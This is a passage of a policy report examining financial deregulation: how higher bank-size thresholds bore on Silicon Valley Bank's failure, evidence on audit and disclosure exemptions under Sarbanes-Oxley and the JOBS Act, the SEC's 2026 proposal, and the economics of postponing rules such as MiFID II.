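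Inflation cannot justify a change of this size. Consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, and the US economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms. The original $50 billion threshold would have risen to about $58 billion if indexed to prices, or about $69 billion if indexed to the size of the economy. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company passed $70 billion in assets at the end of 2019, so an indexed threshold would have applied to it soon afterwards.

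### Silicon Valley Bank under the two sets of rules

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology and life sciences companies and took deposits from them and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital investment in the sector surged. Federal Reserve staff compared the requirements on the bank and its parent when it failed with those they would have faced at the same size under the old rules.

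| Duty | Under the old rules | In fact, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024, then every two years |
| Stress tests by the company | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full ratio, published quarterly | None; 70% version due in late 2023 |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from mid-2022 |
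| Losses on available-for-sale bonds | Deducted from capital | Not deducted |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | Required from July 2019 | Not required |

Higher thresholds account for only part of the difference. The parent company crossed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021, but the rules gave it time to prepare. A bank that crossed the threshold by the end of September had to comply with the stress test rules from January of the second year after, in this case 2023. Since the Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, the bank's first test would have come in 2024, but it failed before then.

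The threshold also determined which team supervised Silicon Valley Bank. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018. This delayed the higher supervisory expectations for the bank by at least three years. Until 2021, it was supervised by a team of about eight people, drawn mostly from examiners of small and regional banks. The large-bank team that took over had 20. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

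### The failure

The bank had put much of its new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. In 2022 rates rose sharply, the bonds lost value, and technology companies began to withdraw deposits. Management made the position worse by removing hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When its model showed that the bank had breached its own limit on interest rate risk, management changed the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay.

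On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. Together, these withdrawals would have come to about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

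Federal insurance covers deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. On March 12 the government promised to protect all of the bank's deposits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, first estimated that the failure would cost the fund about $20 billion. It put the cost of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, at about $2.5 billion, and that of First Republic Bank, which failed in May, at about $13 billion. Banks finance the fund through premiums, and the FDIC charged larger banks extra to recover what it had spent on uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

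### Would the old rules have helped?

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days after the failure. Fed staff who had not supervised the bank directly finished it in under seven weeks. They blamed the bank's directors and managers, and they blamed supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and failing to make it fix the ones they found. They also blamed the 2018 and 2019 changes and a shift towards gentler supervision, which they believed had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

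The strongest evidence against the threshold changes concerns liquidity. Fed staff estimated from the bank's own reported data that its full liquidity coverage ratio was below the 100% minimum at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with a low of 73% in September 2022. To comply, the bank would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023. It would have passed the reduced version in the 2019 rules throughout, with a ratio of about 102% or 103%, although even that version did not yet apply to it.

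The evidence on capital is weaker. Deducting the losses on available-for-sale bonds would have lowered the parent company's common equity ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above 7%. The company would also have met the old leverage requirement and the net stable funding ratio. Its larger losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds classed as held to maturity. These losses exceeded its $13.7 billion of common equity capital, but neither the old nor the new rules required it to deduct them.

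Full compliance with the liquidity rule would not have covered the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's figures imply that the rule would have required the bank to hold enough to cover outflows of $80 billion to $90 billion over a month. Depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw about $140 billion in two days. Holding exactly what the rule required would have left the bank more than $50 billion short unless it could borrow against its other assets. It was badly prepared to do that because it had not tested its access to the Fed's emergency lending in 2022.

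The old rules could have helped only by changing the bank's behaviour earlier. A bank that reported a ratio of 73% would have had to explain the figure to supervisors, and its quarterly disclosures would have shown investors that something was wrong. It might then have sold bonds sooner or attracted steadier deposits. But Fed staff acknowledge that it could also have avoided the full ratio by keeping its foreign exposure under the $10 billion threshold. They say only that the old requirements "may have" made the bank more resilient, and that it is quite difficult to separate the causes of a single failure.

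### The case against blaming the thresholds

Critics of the Fed's review argue that the stress tests Silicon Valley Bank escaped would have missed the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, Treasury rates fell in the severe scenario for 2022. Falling rates raise the value of existing bonds, so the Fed's test would have made the bank's main weakness look like a strength. The old rules also required the company to design its own scenarios, which might have exposed the risk. But management had just altered its interest rate model to remove an inconvenient result, so there is little reason to expect it would have designed a revealing test.

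Supervisors also had warnings under the rules that did apply. The bank repeatedly failed its own internal liquidity stress test from July 2022, the first month the Fed required one. This breached a federal rule, and supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as an operational matter. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials had decided to watch internal tests more closely because the liquidity coverage ratio no longer applied to some banks. Yet they left this bank out of their 2022 comparison of liquidity across large banks.

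Supervisors rarely lacked information about the bank's problems, but they were slow to act on it. Federal Reserve staff count 54 formal findings against the bank and its parent from 2019 onwards. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks. In an April 2020 letter, quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors criticised the independence and resources of its risk managers but still rated management satisfactory. They did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required it to improve, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

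The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that the Fed wrongly blamed the 2018 reform for damage done by inflation and the Fed's own rapid rate rises (American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*). Rising rates did cause the losses, but they hit every American bank and most survived, so they explain when this bank failed better than why it did.

Signature and First Republic also weaken the claim that the 2018 Act caused all three failures. The enhanced standards applied to holding companies, and neither bank had one. Raising the asset threshold for those standards therefore barely changed either bank's duties, although the Act ended a separate requirement for banks of their size to run their own stress tests.

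The authorship of the 2023 review is also in dispute. Michelle Bowman, a member of the Fed's board, objected that it was the work of one board member and that her colleagues had not reviewed it before publication (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and commissioned an outside review from the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) summarises the first findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said that "the delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate".

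The Fed has not published Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. The initial findings assess three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the exercise "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". She and two other senators had already pointed out, in a letter quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman*, that Bowman voted for the earlier deregulation. Barr also had an interest, since he wanted stricter rules.

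The two reviews conflict less than their sponsors suggest. Starling's finding, as Bowman reports it, concerns why supervisors were slow to act once they had seen the problems, not whether the bank should have held more liquid assets or whether the large-bank team should have arrived three years earlier. Staff interviewed in 2023 described pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though they knew of no formal policy requiring it. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they expected policymakers not to support it. Such pressure could easily produce the cautious culture that Starling describes.

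On this evidence, the higher thresholds probably removed several early warnings and one binding constraint, but bad management and slow supervision did more to cause the failure. One bank's failure is not enough to establish how much difference the missing duties would have made.

### Studies of banks around the thresholds

Economists have used size thresholds to compare larger numbers of banks. If a rule that starts at $50 billion cost banks nothing, about as many banks would be just below that size as just above it. A cluster just below shows that some banks are giving up growth to avoid the rule. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used this distortion in the sizes of American banks to estimate what Dodd-Frank cost them. The cost was substantial, but well below what banks themselves reported. Estimates of savings based on what firms tell officials, as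 in the Standard Cost Model, may therefore be too high.

When banks cluster below a threshold, the threshold can also restrain lending. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion grew more slowly after Dodd-Frank passed. Raising a threshold frees banks near the old one but gives others the same incentive to stay below the new one. A fast-growing bank may still cross both, as Silicon Valley Bank showed.

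Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, compared banks that the stress tests affected to different degrees. The most affected banks moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans, but total credit did not fall because smaller banks took over some of the business. Small firms that depended on a tested bank may still have paid more, but the study gives little support to the idea that exempting banks from the tests would greatly increase overall lending.

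The best evidence on risk compares similar banks in different Fed districts. The Fed supervises through 12 regional districts, so a bank that is among the largest in one district might be only middling in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that the largest banks in each district received more of supervisors' time than similar banks in other districts. The largest banks also held less risky loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits.

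That result matters to the argument over Silicon Valley Bank because it suggests that supervisory attention reduces risk without obviously hurting the bank. A threshold that delays such attention could therefore do harm even if every formal rule stayed the same. But these studies mostly cover the period before the 2018 Act took full effect. They measure the effects of the duties while they applied, and lifting the duties may not exactly reverse those effects.

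### What regulators have done since 2023

Regulators responded to the failures mostly with proposals. In 2023 they proposed capital rules that would have required every bank with over $100 billion in assets to count losses on available-for-sale bonds, ending the option to exclude them that Silicon Valley Bank had used. They estimated the package would raise common equity requirements by 16% for the holding companies affected, and banks fought it. A revised version in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. Neither version became final. The FDIC did adopt stricter rules in 2024 on the plans that banks with over $100 billion in assets must prepare for their own failure.

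Since 2025 policy has moved the other way. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models each year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes a bank's requirements steadier but slower to respond when its condition worsens. Publishing the scenarios in advance could expose omissions such as the 2022 rate rise, but it also lets banks adjust their holdings to pass.

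Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise since 2024. The Fed revised its rating system in the meantime, so the rise does not show that banks are better run. Silicon Valley Bank had satisfactory management ratings until seven months before it failed.

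Bowman's reforms follow from her view that supervision failed. She plans to reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one person in charge, and examination teams must now report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Clearer responsibility might have led to faster action in 2022. But if slow supervision was the main cause of the failure, relaxing the rules makes good supervision more important, and a much smaller staff has to provide it. Banking assets had already grown by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3%.

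The Fed plans to raise the size thresholds at which tougher standards apply to banks (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Bowman told Congress on December 1, 2026 that fixed dollar limits draw in more banks as the economy grows, even if those banks have become no riskier. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that some limits have not changed in four decades and that the Fed would adjust them every five years. Regular indexing addresses a real problem and avoids sudden jumps like the one in 2018, but its effect on protection will depend mainly on where the new limits start. In June, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker 2026) named American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the biggest beneficiaries.

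The board is also due to vote on final capital rules on December 10, 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

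## Exempting smaller companies from audits and disclosure

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set the $50 billion threshold for banks, also exempted about 5,500 small listed companies from having an outside auditor check their financial controls. Two years later, the JOBS Act reduced the duties of newly listed companies. Economists can study these exemptions far better than the failure of a single bank, because they can compare thousands of exempt companies with thousands of others. Most of the exempt companies saved money, while the losses fell mainly on shareholders in a minority of them. In May 2026 the regulator proposed lighter duties for four in five listed companies.

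### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. One common control stops the clerk who pays suppliers from also adding new ones to the supplier list. Without it, a dishonest clerk could invent a supplier and pay himself, and the accounts would show an ordinary expense.

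Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on the managers' assessment. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, this means auditors must test controls they would not normally examine when auditing the accounts alone. Managers may not call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error going unnoticed.

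A company must disclose a material weakness but does not have to fix it. *SOX after Ten Years*, a research review by Coates and Srinivasan (2014), cites a study of 733 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in the three years to 2006. Most fixed them within a year, but 30% were still reporting the same weakness after three years. Share prices fell by about 1% on average when companies disclosed such weaknesses. Section 404 therefore protects investors mainly by giving them information, and section 404(b) provides the independent check on that information.

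### Seven years of postponement

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first planned to apply section 404 to all listed companies at once, but then set later compliance dates for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Larger American companies began to comply in November 2004. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) traces the dates for small companies up to 2006, and GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) gives the final date.

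| SEC decision | Auditor's opinion required for financial years ending from |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | September 2003 |
| May 2003 | April 2005 |
| February 2004 | July 2005 |
| March 2005 | July 2006 |
| September 2005 | July 2007 |
| August 2006 (proposal) | December 2008 |
| Final postponement | June 2010 |

The SEC had practical reasons for the early delays. Auditors had no standard for the new work until the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees them, issued one in March 2004. The first audits were expensive, and in 2007 the board replaced the standard with one that required fewer procedures. SEC staff concluded in a 2011 study, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, that compliance costs had fallen since the 2007 change.

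Small companies never had to pay for the cheaper audit, because the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them on July 21, 2010, five weeks after the last date in the table. By then their managers had been assessing controls for more than two years, and that duty remained. Some companies had also prepared for the auditors. GAO counted 435 exempt companies that voluntarily obtained the auditor's opinion in 2009, 70% more than the year before but only 6.9% of the total. Requirements in other fields have also been delayed and then repealed.

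### What the audit cost

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies with floats just above and just below the $75 million threshold in 2004. These companies should be much alike, so a sharp difference between the two groups probably comes from the rule. Small companies that had to comply paid about twice as much in audit fees in the first year. They reported their earnings more cautiously, but their market value fell relative to that of exempt companies. Investors apparently thought the rule's costs to these companies exceeded its benefits.

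Iliev's estimate comes from the most expensive year, under the original auditing standard. Four accounting researchers led by Jenny McCallen later applied a similar method to companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. They reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that audit fees were 50% higher at companies that complied, and overheads, their measure of internal costs, were 25% higher. The cost of the rule depended on how strictly regulators enforced it. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its earlier size from 2011, after regulators began in 2010 to scrutinise auditors' testing of controls more closely.

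GAO found a smaller increase among 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid auditors to test their controls early. GAO chose the companies at random but warns that the sample is too small to represent all listed companies.

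Section 404 also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. A widely cited industry estimate put the cost at about 0.5% of revenue for a multibillion-dollar company and up to 3% for a small one. In an SEC survey of 2,901 companies in 2008–09, only 19% saw a net benefit from section 404, and 20% thought the costs and benefits were equal.

### Staying small to keep the exemption

Gao and colleagues suspected that some companies would hold back their growth to stay under $75 million. To test this, they compared companies below the line with slightly larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies had little reason to shrink, because until the end of 2005 they could escape the duty only if their revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. Using a difference-in-differences design, Gao and colleagues compared the gap between the two groups in 2003–2005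 with the gap in 1999–2001, before the law existed.

Companies below the threshold became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to stay below it the following year. Those closest to it, with floats above $45 million, cut their investment by about 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller companies that also had the postponement. They were also more likely to pay cash out to shareholders, and they reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

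Some companies also appear to have held down their share price. The SEC measures float once a year, on the last business day of the second financial quarter. In that quarter, companies below the line issued a larger proportion of bad news than the comparison group and were less likely to report higher earnings. Their earnings then rebounded by more than usual in the third quarter, which suggests that they had shifted income from the second quarter to the third. The evidence on bad news comes from only 175 observations, but it is consistent with the other findings.

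Managers might have wanted to avoid an audit because it would expose how they benefited at shareholders' expense. In the published 2009 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues report no evidence of this, so the cost of compliance is the likelier motive. The exemption was meant to help small firms, but it gave companies approaching the threshold a reason not to invest. Gao and colleagues estimate that there were several hundred such companies, so the loss to the economy was probably small.

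### What exempt companies left unreported

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares the savings from the exemption with its harm. It estimates that, without the exemption, the 5,302 exempt companies studied would have paid their auditors $388 million more from 2007 to 2014, or about $73,000 per company over the period.

The harm came from companies that reported effective controls when their controls were weak. The number of such companies has to be estimated because hidden weaknesses don't appear in the accounts. According to a summary by the legal blog Free Writings (2018), the study estimated that 9.3% of the exempt companies that reported effective controls had weak ones, and that an outside audit would have lowered this to 5.8%. Auditors would have caught only about a third of the cases. That is consistent with two studies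 of companies that later had to correct their accounts, in which only about a third had received a warning about their controls beforehand.

Ge and colleagues give two figures for the resulting losses:

- $719 million in lower operating performance, because companies did not fix weaknesses they had not disclosed.
- $935 million in market value that fell later than it should have, because investors did not know about the weaknesses.

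The two figures should not be added together, because much of the second is a transfer between investors. A share price that stays too high for a year benefits those who sell during that year at the expense of those who buy. The first figure is closer to a true loss, though companies that hide bad controls may also be badly run in ways that an audit would not have fixed.

Counting only the first figure, the estimated loss was nearly twice the saving. An investor who held shares in every exempt company would have ended up worse off, although most of those companies had gained. This helps explain why so few companies volunteered for the audit. Managers of well-run companies could see the fee they avoided, while the losses occurred at other companies whose managers did not want to be checked.

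Other evidence is more favourable to the exemption. In 2020 the SEC extended it to most companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float of up to $700 million, a change it had proposed in *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019). Many of these companies are biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before selling anything. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies just under and just over the revenue limit in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (2019, last revised 2024). They found no increase in material weaknesses or accounting errors among the newly exempt. In earlier work on companies around the $75 million line, they had also found no sign that the audit made accounts more reliable.

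The two groups of researchers studied different companies. Many of the companies exempted in 2020 had already been through several years of audits and had little revenue to account for, while those that Ge and colleagues studied were mostly smaller and had never had to undergo an audit. The researchers also measured different things. A company can have weak controls for years without anyone discovering an error in its accounts, and errors may be harder to discover when no auditor tests the controls. SEC officials raised this possibility with GAO when they discussed trends in restatements, which are corrections to accounts that companies have already published.

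From 2005 to 2011, exempt companies made up 60% of listed companies and 64% of those that restated their accounts. In 2014–2016, according to the SEC, small exempt companies made serious corrections slightly less often than mid-sized companies that had the audit (2.5% a year compared with 2.7%). Newly listed companies with a JOBS Act exemption had a higher rate, 4.0%, but they were also younger. These figures do not separate the effect of the audit from that of company size or age.

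### The JOBS Act

The number of American companies going public fell sharply after 2000, especially among small companies, and business groups blamed Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress responded with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, which created the "emerging growth company" category for newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue, a limit that has since risen to $1.235 billion. A company can keep this status for up to five years after going public, but loses it sooner if it grows too large.

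The act exempts these companies from section 404(b). It also lets them publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executive pay and adopt some new accounting standards later. Two other provisions reduce the risk of trying to list by letting a company show its draft documents to the SEC confidentially and sound out large investors before committing itself ("testing the waters").

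It is doubtful that the audit requirement in section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley caused the decline in small-company listings. Coates and Srinivasan point out that these listings had already fallen in 2001, before the law passed, and did not recover after Congress exempted small companies from the audit in 2010. Most of the companies that left the stock market after 2002 had always been too small for section 404(b) to apply, and British companies were leaving at a similar rate. In 2011, SEC staff also found no conclusive evidence that section 404(b) affected listings.

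The JOBS Act nevertheless seems to have increased the number of initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sales of shares to the public). Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that it led to about 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of about 25%, after allowing for the good market conditions at the time. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies accounted for much of the rise. A 2023 study by Mengyao Cheng, summarised by GAO, found that emerging growth companies were about 33% more likely to complete an offering after announcing it publicly.

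*The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) studied 312 emerging growth companies and found no reduction in the accounting, legal or underwriting fees they paid to list. Underpricing, the main indirect cost, was higher. If a company sells 10 million shares at $10 and they close at $12 on the first day, it could have raised up to $20 million more, and new investors receive the difference. Underpricing tends to be larger when buyers know less about a company, because they want a discount for the risk. A 2021 study that GAO cites found lower underwriting fees, but also more underpricing.

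Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017), in *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms*, found that investors were more uncertain about the value of companies that used the act's provisions. These companies' shares also had a wider bid-ask spread, the gap between the price a buyer pays and the price a seller receives. A wide spread usually means that traders fear dealing with someone who knows more than they do.

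### Why all three findings can be true

More companies can go public even when doing so has become no cheaper, or has become more expensive, because they consider more than fees and underpricing. Suppose a drug company expects to lose $3 million more through underpricing because it discloses less, but keeping its plans from competitors for longer is worth $5 million to it. It will list anyway, which adds to the number of listings, raises the average cost of listing and leaves investors less certain about what they are buying.

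The act may also have changed which companies list. If it drew in more secretive or riskier companies, average underpricing and uncertainty would rise even if no individual company's costs had changed. Some of the savings also come only after listing. Even without the exemption from section 404(b), a newly listed company would not need an auditor's opinion under that section until its second annual report, so the exemption could hardly have reduced the fees it paid to list.

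None of these studies can show which provision mattered. Confidential filing and testing the waters reduce the chance of an embarrassing public failure, and investors permanently lose nothing because the company still publishes its documents before it sells shares. If those provisions caused most of the extra listings, Congress could have gained most of those listings without relaxing audit requirements. GAO considers the act's effect on the number of listings unclear, partly because that number depends so heavily on market conditions. Offerings rose in 2013, then fell until 2020.

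Founders and early investors gained because they could sell their shares or raise money when their companies might otherwise have stayed private. The companies also kept more information confidential and spent less on compliance. Investors who bought at the offering price gained from the underpricing, at the expense of the existing owners. Those who traded the shares later faced wider spreads and had less information. The existing owners had chosen this trade-off, but later investors could only protect themselves by offering a lower price, if they recognised the risk.

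The exemptions may also harm the companies themselves in the longer term. Divakaruni and Jones (2021) compared newly listed companies before and after they lost their exemptions. Exempt companies invested more in buildings, equipment, innovation and acquisitions, but their growth prospects declined faster. Companies that lost the exemptions used their money better. Divakaruni and Jones conclude that lighter disclosure allowed managers to invest inefficiently. Companies also mature over those years, which may explain part of the change.

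This looks like the opposite of what happened at the $75 million line, where companies cut investment to stay exempt. The exemptions probably had different effects because they end differently. A company could keep the small-company exemption indefinitely by staying below the line. Most emerging growth companies are well below the revenue limit and lose their status after five years even if they don't grow, so they have little to gain by cutting investment.

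### The SEC's proposal of 2026

The SEC can widen the audit exemption without a vote in Congress, because the Dodd-Frank Act exempts companies that are neither "accelerated filers" nor "large accelerated filers" and lets the SEC define both terms. The SEC widened the exemption in 2020. On May 19, 2026, it proposed a much larger expansion as part of an agenda it calls "Make IPOs Great Again".

Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* summarises the proposal, which would reduce the SEC's overlapping categories of companies to two main ones. Only large companies, those with a float of at least $2 billion, would have the full duties. All others would be exempt from section 404(b) and could use the reduced disclosures now reserved for small and newly listed companies. Newly public companies would also have a five-year "on-ramp",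 according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026).

The share of companies in the lighter category would rise from 64.6% to 80.8%, Mondaq reports. About 6,000 companies file on domestic forms, so roughly 970 more would qualify, though some are emerging growth companies already exempt from the audit. The new threshold is more than 26 times the old $75 million. Consumer prices have less than doubled since 2003, so inflation does not explain the increase.

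The SEC's best argument is that the exempt companies would account for only 6.5% of the market's total public float, by the SEC's estimate cited in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, so most of investors' money would remain in companies with the full duties. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) adds that investors could benefit if the change persuaded more companies to go public or stay public. The risk is greater than the 6.5% share suggests, though, if errors and weak controls are more common among smaller companies.

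In a letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal as drafted. He objects that Congress meant emerging growth status to be temporary, while the proposal would make light duties the permanent default for every company below the threshold. These companies could also leave risk factors out of their periodic reports. He doubts that the SEC's power to define two categories lets it exempt most listed companies from rules that Congress wrote for them.

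Research gives only limited support for the change. McCallen and colleagues found no harm from exempting companies with low revenue, but many of the companies the SEC would now exempt have substantial sales and more complicated accounts. The JOBS Act studies concern companies when they list, and the increase in listings they attribute to the act may have come from confidential filing, which companies can already use. A permanent exemption based on size would also give companies approaching $2 billion the same reason to stay below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found at $75 million.

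The evidence is better for the other half of the May package, which would make it easier for public companies to sell new shares. *The Real Effects of Equity Issuance Frictions* (Gustafson and Iliev, 2015) studied an earlier reform that let small listed companies issue shares more quickly. Affected companies raised 40% more equity a year, paid 5.6 percentage points less to issue it and increased their investment by 19%. The reform removed a delay for companies that already published regular accounts, so it was closer to simplification than removing an independent check is.

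Audit firms also have an interest in the outcome. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they could lose more than $400 million in fees and are trying to protect them. Those fees are most of what companies would save on outside audits. The SEC had not adopted either half of the package by the end of October 2026.

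## Postponing the start date: whether firms prepare and whether the rule arrives

Sponsors of a stop-the-clock amendment promise that the public will still get the full protection, but this requires firms to use the extra time to prepare and the government to still want the rule when the new date comes. The SEC, for example, postponed the audit of internal controls at small companies for seven years, and then Congress permanently exempted those companies.

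### The arithmetic of a postponement

A new rule usually imposes a one-off cost on firms, for redesigning products or installing systems, and then a yearly cost. Postponing the start date spares them the yearly cost for as long as the delay lasts. They still have to pay the one-off cost later, so they save only the interest on it.

The public loses the rule's protection for the length of the delay. The loss can last longer if the rule exempts products already on the market, because a later date lets more products qualify for the exemption and firms may go on selling them for years.

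- Firms' gain = yearly cost × years of delay + interest on the one-off cost
- Public's loss = harm the rule would have prevented per year × years of delay + later harm from products that escape the rule permanently

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requires makers of electric heaters to fit a safety switch. Redesigning the heaters costs the industry €100 million, and the switches cost €20 million a year. Each year's sales of heaters without the switch lead to fires that cost the public €50 million. The government postpones the rule by two years, and the interest rate is 4%.

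The makers save €40 million on switches and about €8 million in interest, or €48 million in all. The public loses €100 million from two more years of unsafe sales. If the makers also use those two years to launch extra models that the rule will never cover, and these cause another €30 million in fire losses, the public's loss rises to €130 million.

Postponement can produce a net benefit if the rule could not have worked on the original date. Suppose the technical standard for the switch is unfinished, and makers who redesign their heaters now will have to spend another €60 million redesigning them again. Postponement then saves them €108 million. If half the makers would have missed the original date and kept selling the old heaters, the public's loss from two years of sales falls to €50 million.

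Neither sum allows for the government dropping the rule during the delay. If that happens, the makers also keep the €100 million and the €20 million for every later year, while the public continues to lose €50 million a year.

The possibility that the government will abandon the rule also affects whether firms prepare. Suppose a redesign costs a firm €1 million if it starts now and €1.3 million if it has to rush at the end. If the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule will be abandoned, waiting costs it €0.91 million on average, which is less than starting now. Waiting is cheaper on average once that chance exceeds about 23%. A postponement can make firms think abandonment is more likely, so a delay meant to give them time to prepare may also lead them to put off preparing.

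American regulators have made the same calculation for a real rule. In *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans; Delay of Compliance Date* (2019), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, postponed limits on payday loans by 15 months. It counted the effect as 1.25 times the rule's yearly costs and benefits and treated the one-off costs as merely deferred. It compared the delay with the timetable already in law, not with the market at the time.

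Other official estimates cover only what firms save. *Advocacy Supports CFPB's Compliance Date Extension for the Small Business Lending Rule* (2025), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms inside the US government, estimated that postponing the rule again would save firms about $48.5 million over ten years. The rule would have required lenders to report data on small firms' loan applications, and the estimate does not account for any loss from having the data later.

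### MiFID II

The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which governs trading in shares, bonds and derivatives, was due to apply from January 3, 2017. Much of it depended on data that nobody had yet gathered in one place. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, had to collect it from about 300 trading venues for about 15 million financial instruments.

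The law firm Orrick reports that ESMA told the European Commission in October 2015 that neither regulators nor firms would have their systems ready in time for MiFID II. One reason, according to Finextra's *European Commission confirms MiFID II delay*, was that firms had to build systems for reporting trades and positions before they had seen the final technical rules. The Commission proposed a one-year delay. Markets Media's *Good News for Unready Firms* cites a survey from about that time in which only 10% of firms called themselves "very ready".

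The Commission kept adopting the detailed MiFID II rules on the original schedule, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes one year delay to MiFID II*. Firms therefore had the extra year to build systems to a known specification. The delay was like the example of the unfinished heater standard, in which complying early would have meant doing the work twice.

MiFID II began to apply on January 3, 2018, with no second general postponement, although preparation was still incomplete. ESMA gave firms six more months to deal with clients who lacked the identification codes that trade reports required, but left the rest of the law in place.

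The delay probably harmed investors little where the law depended on the missing data, because those parts could not have worked in January 2017. But it also postponed provisions that needed no new database, such as limits on the commissions that financial advisers may keep. Postponing only the reporting duties would have protected investors sooner, although firms would then have had to comply with the law in two stages.

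### Strong customer authentication

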